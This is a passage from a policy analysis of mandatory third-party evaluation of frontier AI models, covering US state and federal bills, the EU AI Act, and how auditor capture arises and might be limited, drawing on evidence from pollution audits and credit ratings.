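Under the amendment, each large developer would publish a risk report at least every 180 days, covering its released models and any internal models that are materially more capable. At least every 120 days, one or more third parties would independently assess each kind of catastrophic risk from the developer's models, how well the models could automate AI research, and whether such automation would make other dangers harder to control.

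In the biology example, an Illinois auditor would check the developer's record of a 25% score. A Massachusetts evaluator would have access to the model and could run its own tasks. If better prompting raised the score to 45%, the evaluator could report that the developer had underestimated the danger, even though the developer had followed its framework. The evaluator would also have to say whether the risk report was complete and rigorously reasoned, and whether the redactions were appropriate.

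The evaluator would publish its own report, so the developer would have less control over what the public is told than in Illinois, where the developer publishes the audit. A developer could hire separate specialists for biology, hacking and loss of control, as long as together they covered everything and each stated what it had examined. This is sensible because experts are scarce and few organisations can test all these risks well.

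However, the amendment does not require an evaluation before release. A developer could release a model just after one evaluation and sell it for almost four months before the next. The amendment also sets no pass mark and gives nobody the power to stop a model after a bad result. The developer would face public criticism and perhaps lawsuits, but could lawfully keep selling the model. The evaluations would produce better information about models than the FRONTIER Act's compliance audits, but Massachusetts would have no equivalent of the federal emergency order.

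The Senate passed its bill on 24 July. According to a summary by the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation (2026), this version included third-party audits and a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The earlier draft had allowed $3 million for repeated violations. The House had passed its own bill on 8 July with no frontier AI provisions, and a committee of six legislators has been trying to reconcile the two bills since 30 July, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The committee includes Barry Finegold, the senator who sponsored the AI provisions.

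By 3 December the negotiators had not agreed. The House budget chair said that legislators might not finish all 12 bills then in negotiation, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic. The bill will lapse unless both chambers approve a common text by 5 January 2027. If they approve one shortly before that deadline and keep the amendment's start date of 1 January, developers could have almost no time to find evaluators.

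Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI about the provision, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI warned that the provision would cause confusion, according to Ryan (2026) in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. OpenAI had supported the Illinois audits, which check compliance and let the developer judge risk.

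### Europe's duty and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the Union, wherever the companies are based. All of them must document their models, and those whose models pose a systemic risk have further duties. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It sets no minimum revenue, so a start-up with one very large model can have these further duties too.

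Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article does not require an outsider to do the testing, so a developer could in principle comply by using an excellent internal team.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. After release, they must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning.

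Developers are exempt from the duty to use outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when a model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. This spares developers from repeating expensive tests after every small update, but the developer makes the comparison itself and may misjudge a model that has gained an unexpected ability. The second is when the developer searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not find a qualified evaluator. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

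The second exception is fair to a developer that has honestly looked for an evaluator, but it weakens the duty most when evaluators are scarce. A developer could also offer terms that few good evaluators would accept. Regulators would have to examine the search as well as its result to tell whether the developer had really tried.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Yet neither Mistral nor xAI had publicly named an outside tester for the model covered by the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. An exception may have applied, or the companies may have kept their tests private, so the public cannot easily check compliance.

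Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

The fines are much larger than those in the American states. A developer with $20 billion in worldwide turnover could owe up to $600 million, compared with $3 million for a repeated violation in Illinois. The Commission's right to examine a model may matter even more, because it allows a government test without the developer's invitation, whether or not the developer has signed the code.

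### Australia's proposed guardrails

In September 2024 Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. One would have required developers and businesses to test their systems before use and monitor them afterwards. Another would have required a conformity assessment, a check that the organisation had met the other guardrails. The organisation itself, a third party or a government body could have carried out the assessment.

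The proposal would therefore have made assessment compulsory, but often without requiring an outsider to do it. It covered everyday harms, such as unfair decisions about jobs, as well as the most capable models, so requiring third parties in every case would have affected thousands of businesses. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead of enacting the guardrails, and planned an AI safety institute to test and monitor new systems.

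### Building a supply of auditors

*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits and that legislators are still learning about the pitfalls. Mandatory audits will not work well if there are too few competent auditors, so some laws deal with the auditors instead of the developers.

California's AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed alongside SB 813 in September 2026, creates a register of AI auditors. The bill's 2025 text required auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing certain audits, and gave the public a way to report misconduct. Virginia's HB 797 is also meant to help build a supply of auditors. A register helps clients find auditors and avoid those with a bad record, but enrolment alone does not show that an auditor can test a frontier model.

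The more ambitious Massachusetts amendment would have the state's attorney general publish qualifications for evaluators, explore a licensing system and support organisations that want to enter the field. If legislators provided the money, the state could also pay for evaluations or arrange a shared fund. The attorney general could rate evaluators on how rigorous their work was and how often they had found real risks. These ratings could help developers and the public tell good evaluators from lenient ones, although an evaluator whose clients' models were unusually safe would have fewer risks to find.

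The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on how many IVOs hold licences and whether they can meet demand. The bill's IVO duty starts a year after the first licensed IVO has room for clients, which avoids requiring an assessment that nobody can perform. But one IVO with room for a single client would be enough to begin that year for every very large developer. If other IVOs were slow to qualify, several of the world's largest AI companies could be competing for the same few assessors.

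## How assessors come to serve those they assess

Only about five companies buy this kind of work at the frontier, so an assessor that loses one of them may not find another. This can discourage it from being strict, even if it has more clients than it can handle and a developer that dismissed it would struggle to find a replacement. A law that requires outside audits therefore has to deal with the danger that auditors will start to please the companies they examine.

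### What capture is

Economists call this danger "capture". The idea comes from George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let any new long-distance carrier start since its creation in 1938. The established airlines gained a great deal from this, while each passenger lost only a little on each ticket. The airlines therefore had much more reason than passengers to follow the board's work and lobby politicians about it.

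AI testing has the same imbalance. A lenient test might earn a developer hundreds of millions of dollars by allowing an earlier release. If the model could help someone hack a hospital, each patient there bears only a tiny extra risk and has probably never heard of the test. Stigler wrote about government regulators, but a private assessor is even more exposed to this pressure, because its income can come directly from the company it examines. But industries do not always get the rules they want. Illinois legislators passed their audit law over the objections of several trade associations.

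Capture is easy to confuse with bribery, honest error and lack of skill. Suppose an assessor reports that a model completes 25% of a set of biology tasks, although a better test would have shown 45%. The developer has captured the assessor if the team knew of better prompts but left them out because the developer had complained about the last report and the contract was due for renewal. The same result would be bribery if the developer secretly paid for the lower figure, an honest error if the assessor's software marked correct answers as wrong, and a lack of skill if nobody on the team knew how to prompt the model well. Capture can occur without a secret payment or false statement, and the assessor may believe that its choices were reasonable.

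A single report rarely shows whether a mistake came from honest error, lack of skill or capture. Honest errors should hurt the developer about as often as they help it. Unskilled testers usually help the developer, because a model looks safer when they miss one of its abilities, but they should miss just as much when the developer is not paying them. A captured assessor is more lenient towards a client that pays, especially one with a lot at stake. Researchers can therefore look for capture by comparing an assessor's work under different payment arrangements, as studies of pollution audits and bond ratings have done.

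### How a developer gains influence

Developers influence assessors most obviously by choosing and paying them. Suppose an assessor earns $1 million a year from each of three developers, and one of them will leave if the next report is harsh. A candid report would lose the assessor $1 million a year. A lenient one would lose it all $3 million if somebody found out, because it would lose its licence. Leniency is therefore more profitable on average unless the chance of discovery is above one in three. For an assessor with 20 such clients, candour would be more profitable if that chance were above one in 20. An assessor with a single client would lose all its income by being candid, so only certain discovery would deter it from leniency. Many assessors are honest whatever it costs them, but a market with so few clients depends on that honesty far more than financial auditing does.

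An assessor that takes no money from a developer may still need access, as METR, UK AISI and CAISI did with OpenAI. It might protect that access by softening a conclusion, or by not asking for records it expects the developer to refuse. Readers of the report would have no way of knowing about a request the assessor never made.

A developer that can withhold reports can get a favourable one without influencing any assessor. Suppose it hires five honest assessors, each with an independent 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. There is an 83% chance that at least one will miss it, and the developer can publish that report and withhold the others. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A duty to disclose every assessment that a developer commissions would also help.

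Moving between jobs creates a more personal conflict of interest. A tester who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to avoid writing a hostile report, even if the tester's current employer is a non-profit. Someone who has just left the developer may find it hard to believe that former colleagues are careless. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction. But the field has few experts, and a two-year ban would keep some of the most knowledgeable out of auditing.

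Helping to write the standard is closest to what Stigler described. If the standard is lax, even an honest auditor will report that the developer has met it. Under the White House accord, the companies are writing the minimum standards for their own controls, and California's working groups on IVOs must include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the systems better than almost anyone, so excluding them would probably produce worse rules. But they will also easily see which threshold their employer's next model can meet.

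### The FrontierMath benchmark

Developers also pay for some of the tests that outsiders use to judge them. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems. Leading models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25%, and Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that an Epoch contractor complained online in January 2025 that mathematicians who had contributed problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

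Epoch then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement but received only ahead of the o3 announcement.

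Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about AI progress, called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". He asked whether OpenAI had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly, and how much advantage it had gained. Even a developer that never trains on a test can run it repeatedly and keep the versions of its model that score best, but OpenAI's rivals could not do this with the problems OpenAI owned.

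Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised for the secrecy but said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the problems for training. An OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, said that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3. Outsiders could not check either statement. Epoch AI also accepted some blame, because its contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

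In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). The gap between this score and the claimed 25% does not show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch said the two tests may have used different sets of problems, one with 180 and the other with 290. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that ARC Prize, another testing organisation, said the released model was smaller than the version it had tested before release.

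Epoch published a result that embarrassed OpenAI, its funder, so there is little sign that the money bought a better score. The money did buy OpenAI exclusive access to the problems and control over when the public learned of its role. People who saw the 25% score in December knew almost nothing about this conflict of interest, so they could not take it into account.

The benchmark also had errors in 42% of its problems, which Epoch AI corrected in June 2026. The errors were a serious failure of quality, but nothing suggests that anyone introduced them to help OpenAI.

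Epoch has since promised to disclose sponsors and data-access agreements from the outset. For a newer set of unsolved problems, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, it charges for access to the programs that check solutions and commits to offering non-exclusive access on uniform terms. Epoch still earns money from developers this way, but they can all buy the same access.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

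The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories. In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat introduced compulsory yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with these audits. Before it began, plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

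Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly placed about half of them under a reformed system for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, usually within about two weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

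The remaining plants kept the usual system. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors, to compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| Readings near the end of the experiment | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
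| Re-check readings of particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported 7% of particle readings as above the limit, while the re-checks put 59% above it. Duflo and colleagues considered whether this was regulatory capture, with officials setting the limits to suit the industry. The re-checks ruled this out, because over 40% of readings across all pollutants exceeded the limits. The auditors had invented believable readings that gave the regulator no reason to act.

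Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants in the reformed system than at their ordinary clients. Lack of skill cannot explain this difference, since the firms evidently knew how to measure pollution when they had a reason to.

Plants in the reformed system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The size of the effect is uncertain, because it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. They think the dirtiest plants responded most because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year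 before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants.

The experiment could not show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, so the new pay rule probably had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, re-checks do little if plants still prefer to hire lenient auditors, and a higher fee does little if nobody checks the work.

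### What carries over to a handful of developers

Auditors respond to whoever controls their pay, and can change quickly when that arrangement changes. This main finding very probably carries over to AI. The fall in pollution, however, depended on a regulator that punished bad results, so a truthful AI audit may change little if no official can act on it and the developer doesn't mind the publicity.

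The Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, but a frontier AI scheme might have only three qualified assessors, and a developer would expect to deal with each of them again. Random assignment would stop the developer from choosing the most lenient assessor, but all three would know that the developer might one day offer them other work.

Re-checks would also have to be more frequent for AI assessors. A Gujarat audit team could have up to 15 plants. If it faked a reading at all 15, and each reading had an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance of at least one re-check would be 96%. For an assessor that reports on a single AI developer twice a year, the chance would be only 36% a year. To create the same deterrent, a regulator would have to re-check nearly every report, which is affordable only because there are so few.

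Some AI results are easier to re-check than pollution readings. A second tester can put the same questions to the same saved version of a model, but an inspector cannot go back and measure last week's smoke. A judgement that safeguards are adequate is much harder to re-check. If assessors' pay depended on agreeing with one another, they might avoid unusual methods that could find dangers the others had missed. Paying assessors for accuracy therefore suits test scores and compliance audits better than judgements of adequacy.

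Established AI assessors are also less likely than Gujarat's auditors to invent numbers. A reform that prevents this may have less effect on an assessor that reports every number correctly but softens the conclusion.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Bond ratings can be used to test for this subtler kind of influence. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and a better rating lets the borrower pay less interest. In 1970, the American agency Moody's switched from charging investors for ratings to charging the companies that issue the bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the gap between these dates to study how the change affected ratings.

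"Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings? Historical Evidence" compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P charged investors, Moody's gave higher ratings. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in the bonds cannot explain this, because Moody's was rating the same ones. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because they were likely to bring in higher fees or because the issuer had more need of a better rating.

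According to Jiang and colleagues, ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved $51,000 a year in 1974. This bias is small compared with the false reports in Gujarat, and no investor could have detected it in a single rating.

The higher ratings were not necessarily worse, and may have contained more information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the change, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. Evidence from more recent ratings is mixed. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared two agencies paid by issuers, S&P and Fitch, with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. They found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch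 was less strict and no more accurate.

Investors have interests too, since someone who already owns a bond benefits from a high rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that agencies paid by investors favour their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors who scrutinise the ratings. If customers paid for AI assessments, a bank that had built its help desk on a model might similarly want the model to get a good report, because replacing it would be expensive.

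These studies suggest that payment by the assessed company biases assessors, but that a skilled assessor with a reputation to protect can still outperform one whose income is more independent. Bonds default often enough for investors to learn which rating agencies are reliable. AI assessors have had less chance to build such reputations, because catastrophes caused by AI have so far been too rare to show which assessors are reliable.

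### Remedies and their costs

**Random assignment** prevents a developer from choosing a lenient assessor, but it matches skills to the work less well, because a team that is excellent at biology may know little about hacking. An agency could reduce this problem by selecting teams at random within each subject, but a subject with only one or two qualified teams would leave little to randomise.

**Pooled fees** prevent a developer from threatening to withhold an assessor's payment. Five developers could each put $2 million a year into a fund that pays assessors a fixed rate. But someone has to set the rate, and assessors will skimp on the work if it is too low. Brundage and colleagues consider alternatives to payment by the audited company urgent enough to devote an appendix to them. An easier partial fix is to require payment in advance, as New York's attorney general did in a 2008 agreement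 with credit rating agencies, so that a client cannot refuse to pay after a bad result.

**Rotation** limits how familiar an assessor and a developer can become. Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but its auditors still filed false reports. If the client chooses the next auditor, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win work. Rotation is also expensive in AI because a new team may need months to understand a developer's systems. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for financial auditors in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

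Re-checks by a second team expose both careless and captured assessors. They can nearly double the cost of the work they cover, and they give more outsiders access to the developer's secrets. The second team must also be independent of the first, or the two may learn to confirm each other's findings.

Losing a licence is a severe penalty, but a regulator with only two licensed assessors will hesitate to impose it. Gujarat's rules allowed the regulator to remove dishonest auditors, but this did not stop the dishonesty. Smaller penalties would be easier to use. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors. It could revoke accreditation or hold auditors to account in other ways, and the government would approve its standards.

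Liability would give an assessor a reason to consider what a victim's lawyer might later ask. But an assessor worth $20 million could pay for at most 2% of a $1 billion loss. The threat of ruin might also keep good assessors out of the market or push them into recommending every possible precaution. A law could protect assessors that follow established good practice and leave the others liable. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of conditional protection.

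**Publication** costs little and lets outsiders compare an assessor's reports across clients. It works best when the assessor publishes the report, because a developer could remove the most damaging parts. Some details, such as working methods for getting past a safeguard, have to stay secret. Publication also works only if readers understand the subject, as the sophisticated investors did in the study of bond ratings.

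### What the FRONTIER Act would leave open

The FRONTIER Act adopts several of these remedies in its rules for IVOs. The table is based on the U.S. House of Representatives text of 22 July 2026.

| Source of influence | What the bill does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment | An IVO must demonstrate independence from the AI industry and report its funding | The developer chooses and pays the IVO |
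| Access | The IVO can demand records, staff and systems, and must report any material limits | Delay and disputes over what is "reasonably necessary" |
| Holding back findings | The government receives the report at the same moment as the developer | The developer redacts the public copy; freedom-of-information requests cannot reach the full one |
| Jobs | IVOs must audit their own staff and leaders for independence | No cooling-off period |
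| Benchmarks | The IVO must submit its benchmarks and methods for approval | No specific rule on who funded them |
| Standards | The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for assessments | Lobbying over those requirements |

The bill deals well with access and secrecy towards the government. Its main weakness is that the developer still chooses and pays the IVO, and the licensing provisions don't prevent the developer from hiring a more agreeable one later. For the simpler compliance audits, the bill bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the result. It leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write them. An IVO could own no shares in the AI industry and still depend on one very large client for nearly all its income.

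The licence rules create an opposite incentive. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This gives the IVO a strong reason to record problems in writing, but it might also list so many weaknesses that officials overlook the important one. The rule also takes effect only if officials discover the failure, which they may not do until after an accident.

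The Under Secretary could discover more by ordering extra assessments that "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, which the bill allows. These assessments would resemble the re-checks in Gujarat, but the bill sets no minimum number and does not require a different IVO to do them.

Lawsuits would add very little pressure. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. By definition, an IVO that followed the bill's rules and the Under Secretary's guidance could not have committed wilful misconduct. If a model destroyed $2 billion of a power company's equipment without injuring anyone, the company could not sue the IVO, even for knowingly hiding the danger.

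Some immunity makes sense, because few small organisations would accept this work if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. But protecting deliberate deception goes much further than that purpose requires. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting facts, but the fines in its verification section apply only to developers. A dishonest IVO would risk losing its licence and perhaps being prosecuted under other laws, but its victims would receive no compensation from it.

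The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on how independent IVOs are and what threatens their independence. It might find, for instance, that lenient IVOs were winning clients from strict ones. But it would have no power to order changes, so a problem might last for years while Congress considered what to do.

Congress could close much of the remaining gap by having the Under Secretary assign IVOs and pay them from a levy. The bill already makes large developers pay a fee to cover the cost of a federal register, so the government would have a way to collect the money.

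### Influence from governments and donors

If a government agency chose and paid the assessors, developers would have less influence over them, but the government would have more. An administration may hope for a good report on a model it wants for its own military, or a bad one if it has quarrelled with the developer. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would have power over every IVO's licence, but would owe the job to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend models. An IVO might guess which conclusion would please the two officials. The bill requires independence from the AI industry but does not expressly require independence from the government.

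The 2025 instruction to NIST to drop several subjects from its risk guidance suggests that political influence can also affect what assessors look for. The bill allows expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences, and these panels would offer some protection if officials did not simply choose members who agreed with them.

Donors can free an assessor from dependence on companies and governments, but they have aims of their own. Epoch AI's *Funders* records a gift of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that accounts for more than nine-tenths of the donations whose size Epoch lists. A donor that worries about AI catastrophes might prefer to fund assessors that find a lot of danger, even if it never asks for a particular result. An assessor that hoped for a renewed grant could then come to exaggerate risks, just as one that hoped for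 a renewed contract could come to play them down.

Nothing in Epoch's record shows that a donor has changed its findings. Epoch does not lobby or recommend policies, and says it seeks full editorial control when choosing partners. It also has several interests that conflict with one another. It has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, including two OpenAI projects in 2026, and it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. These interests do not necessarily offset one another, because a client may matter most to one project and a donor to another.

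Epoch's list at least lets readers judge these interests, which they could not do when FrontierMath first appeared. But disclosure does not make an assessor independent, and a developer that receives an unwelcome report can use the same list to argue that the assessor's donors wanted the developer to fail.

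## Whether rival firms and states could trust one rating body

Five rival developers already let one examiner, CAISI, test their models before release. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, adding to its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But CAISI does not publish grades that rank the five. A rating body would, and the lowest-ranked company would have a strong motive to dispute its grade. A foreign government would trust CAISI even less, because it is part of the US Commerce Department.

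### What a sceptical rival would need

A rating is fair only if the testers can bring out the abilities of every model equally well. Testers who know how to prompt Claude but not Gemini will miss more of Gemini's dangerous abilities and give it a better safety grade than it deserves. Anthropic could then reasonably complain even if the testers had never taken money from Google.

A rating body's impartiality depends on what it chooses to measure as well as on its finances, because almost any choice favours some companies over others. It would also see the unreleased models and security weaknesses of several competitors, so each would have to trust it not to leak this information.

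A company or government that doubts a grade needs some way to check it. If the rating body publishes its questions, anyone can repeat the test, but developers can also train models on them. The body could partly solve this by publishing a cryptographic hash of its question file before testing. A hash is a short code, computed from the file, that changes if anyone alters the file. A year later, the body could retire the questions and publish them. Anyone could then confirm that they match the hash and run them on a saved version of the model.

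This would show that the body had not changed the questions after seeing the answers, but not that the questions were good. It also wouldn't work for questions too dangerous ever to publish, such as detailed ones about pathogens. A sceptic would have to send an expert to read those in a secure room.

### One examiner or several

A single rating body would give every developer the same test, so customers could compare the results and no developer could choose the most lenient assessor. Fewer organisations would hold developers' secrets. If each body has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 2% with one body and almost 10% with five. However, a leak from the single body could expose every developer.

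The argument for several rating bodies is that a single body's blind spots would affect every grade. A developer that captured that body would capture the whole system, and no competing assessor could notice. A single body would also have less reason to improve its methods, which matters because tests go out of date within months. Anthropic seems to prefer several bodies. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the outside evaluators the company has promised to embed will come from more than one organisation.

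The number of assessors matters less than the rule for combining their results. Suppose each assessor independently has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model and a 10% chance of failing a safe one.

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a safe model fails |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor decides | 20% | 10% |
| The developer uses the best of three results | 49% | 0.1% |
| The majority of three decides | 10% | 3% |
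| All three must pass the model | 0.8% | 27% |

Three assessors are much better than one at catching danger if all three must agree that a model is safe, but much worse if the developer can choose among their results. Requiring agreement helps less if the assessors' mistakes are not independent, for instance because they all use the same public tests.

Bond ratings provide some evidence on what happens when assessors compete for clients. Moody's and S&P had dominated the rating of American corporate bonds for decades when a third agency, Fitch, began to gain market share in the late 1990s. Fitch's share grew more in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used these differences to see how the two older agencies responded. Where Fitch had a larger share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also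 matched how investors priced each bond less closely and became worse at predicting default. One explanation is that a good reputation is worth less to an agency that expects competitors to take some of its future profits.

Other researchers have disputed this. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relationship between Fitch's share and ratings once they accounted for lasting differences between industries. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found the opposite effect when S&P began rating insurance companies, a market that another agency, A.M. Best, had dominated. S&P set a higher standard than A.M. Best for a similar rating, and strong insurers sought a second rating from S&P to distinguish themselves.

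A new assessor can win clients by being strict if the clients' customers care how strict it is. AI companies' customers have little reason to care when the harm falls on other people, so competition among assessors is more likely to lower standards for catastrophic risks.

### Private regulators under a public licensor

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a way for private regulators to compete without letting standards fall. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show their methods will achieve it. Every company in the industry would have to buy regulation from one of them, but could choose which one and switch.

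The private regulators write detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to do this cheaply and well. One might require certain tests, while another might install software that monitors the cars. The government checks the results and can withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients cause too many accidents. IVOs developed from this idea, and Hadfield has promoted them too.

The plan works best when the government can measure the outcome quickly. Car accidents are common enough for a lax regulator's clients to stand out within a year or two, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that. If the government tolerated one catastrophe per 1,000 years of a developer's operation, a regulator with three clients would oversee only 30 developer-years in a decade. Even if its clients were ten times more dangerous than the limit allowed, there would be about a 74% chance that none of them had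 a catastrophe in that decade. Without a catastrophe, the regulator would look successful and could attract more clients by being cheap.

The government would therefore have to judge private regulators by near misses and by its own tests of their clients' models. It would need skilled testers to do this, although private regulators are appealing partly because they reduce the government's need for such testers.

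*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares CAISI and IVOs as possible gatekeepers for new models. CAISI would have clear authority and easier access to classified information. But government agencies can be slow, and the White House could use control over releases for political purposes. Sexton's example is the June 2026 export order against Anthropic's Fable 5. It came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, and Sexton asks whether officials would have treated it the same way.

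IVOs could make the assessment somewhat more independent of the White House. But developers would pay the IVOs, which would find it harder to get classified information. Sexton also points out that the FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to decide before a release whether a model should reach the public. The Secretary of Commerce could block a dangerous model but would not have to approve a safe one.

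Both options depend on CAISI having more money. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year. With that, CAISI could give every developer the same core tests, which would make their results comparable, and re-check some of the IVOs' work. The IVOs would do the longer, deeper examinations inside each company. The political risk would remain, because the Secretary could still act on the results.

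### Raters that already exist

Three organisations already do part of a rating body's job. The Future of Life Institute grades companies in its AI Safety Index. MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades models with a test called AILuminate. METR measures models from competing developers on a common scale.

AILuminate, which MLCommons launched in December 2024, is the closest to a product label. Its testers send a chatbot thousands of prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Other AI models then judge whether each answer breaks the rules. MLCommons publishes some of the prompts for practice and hides the rest.

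The grade mostly depends on how the chatbot compares with a set of reference models. If the reference models break the rules on 2% of prompts, a chatbot that does so on fewer than 1% is "very good" and one that does so on more than 6% is "poor". The top grade, "excellent", requires a rate below 0.1%, and none of the first group of chatbots achieved it. The scale is easy to understand, but because each prompt is a single message, a good grade reveals little about whether a model could carry out a long cyberattack or hide its behaviour from its developer.

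METR estimates the length of task a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The results put models from different developers on one scale, and METR publishes them without giving a pass or a fail. But the scale is nearing its upper limit. METR's end-of-year update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A test that lasts weeks is expensive because someone has to pay skilled people to do the same work for comparison.

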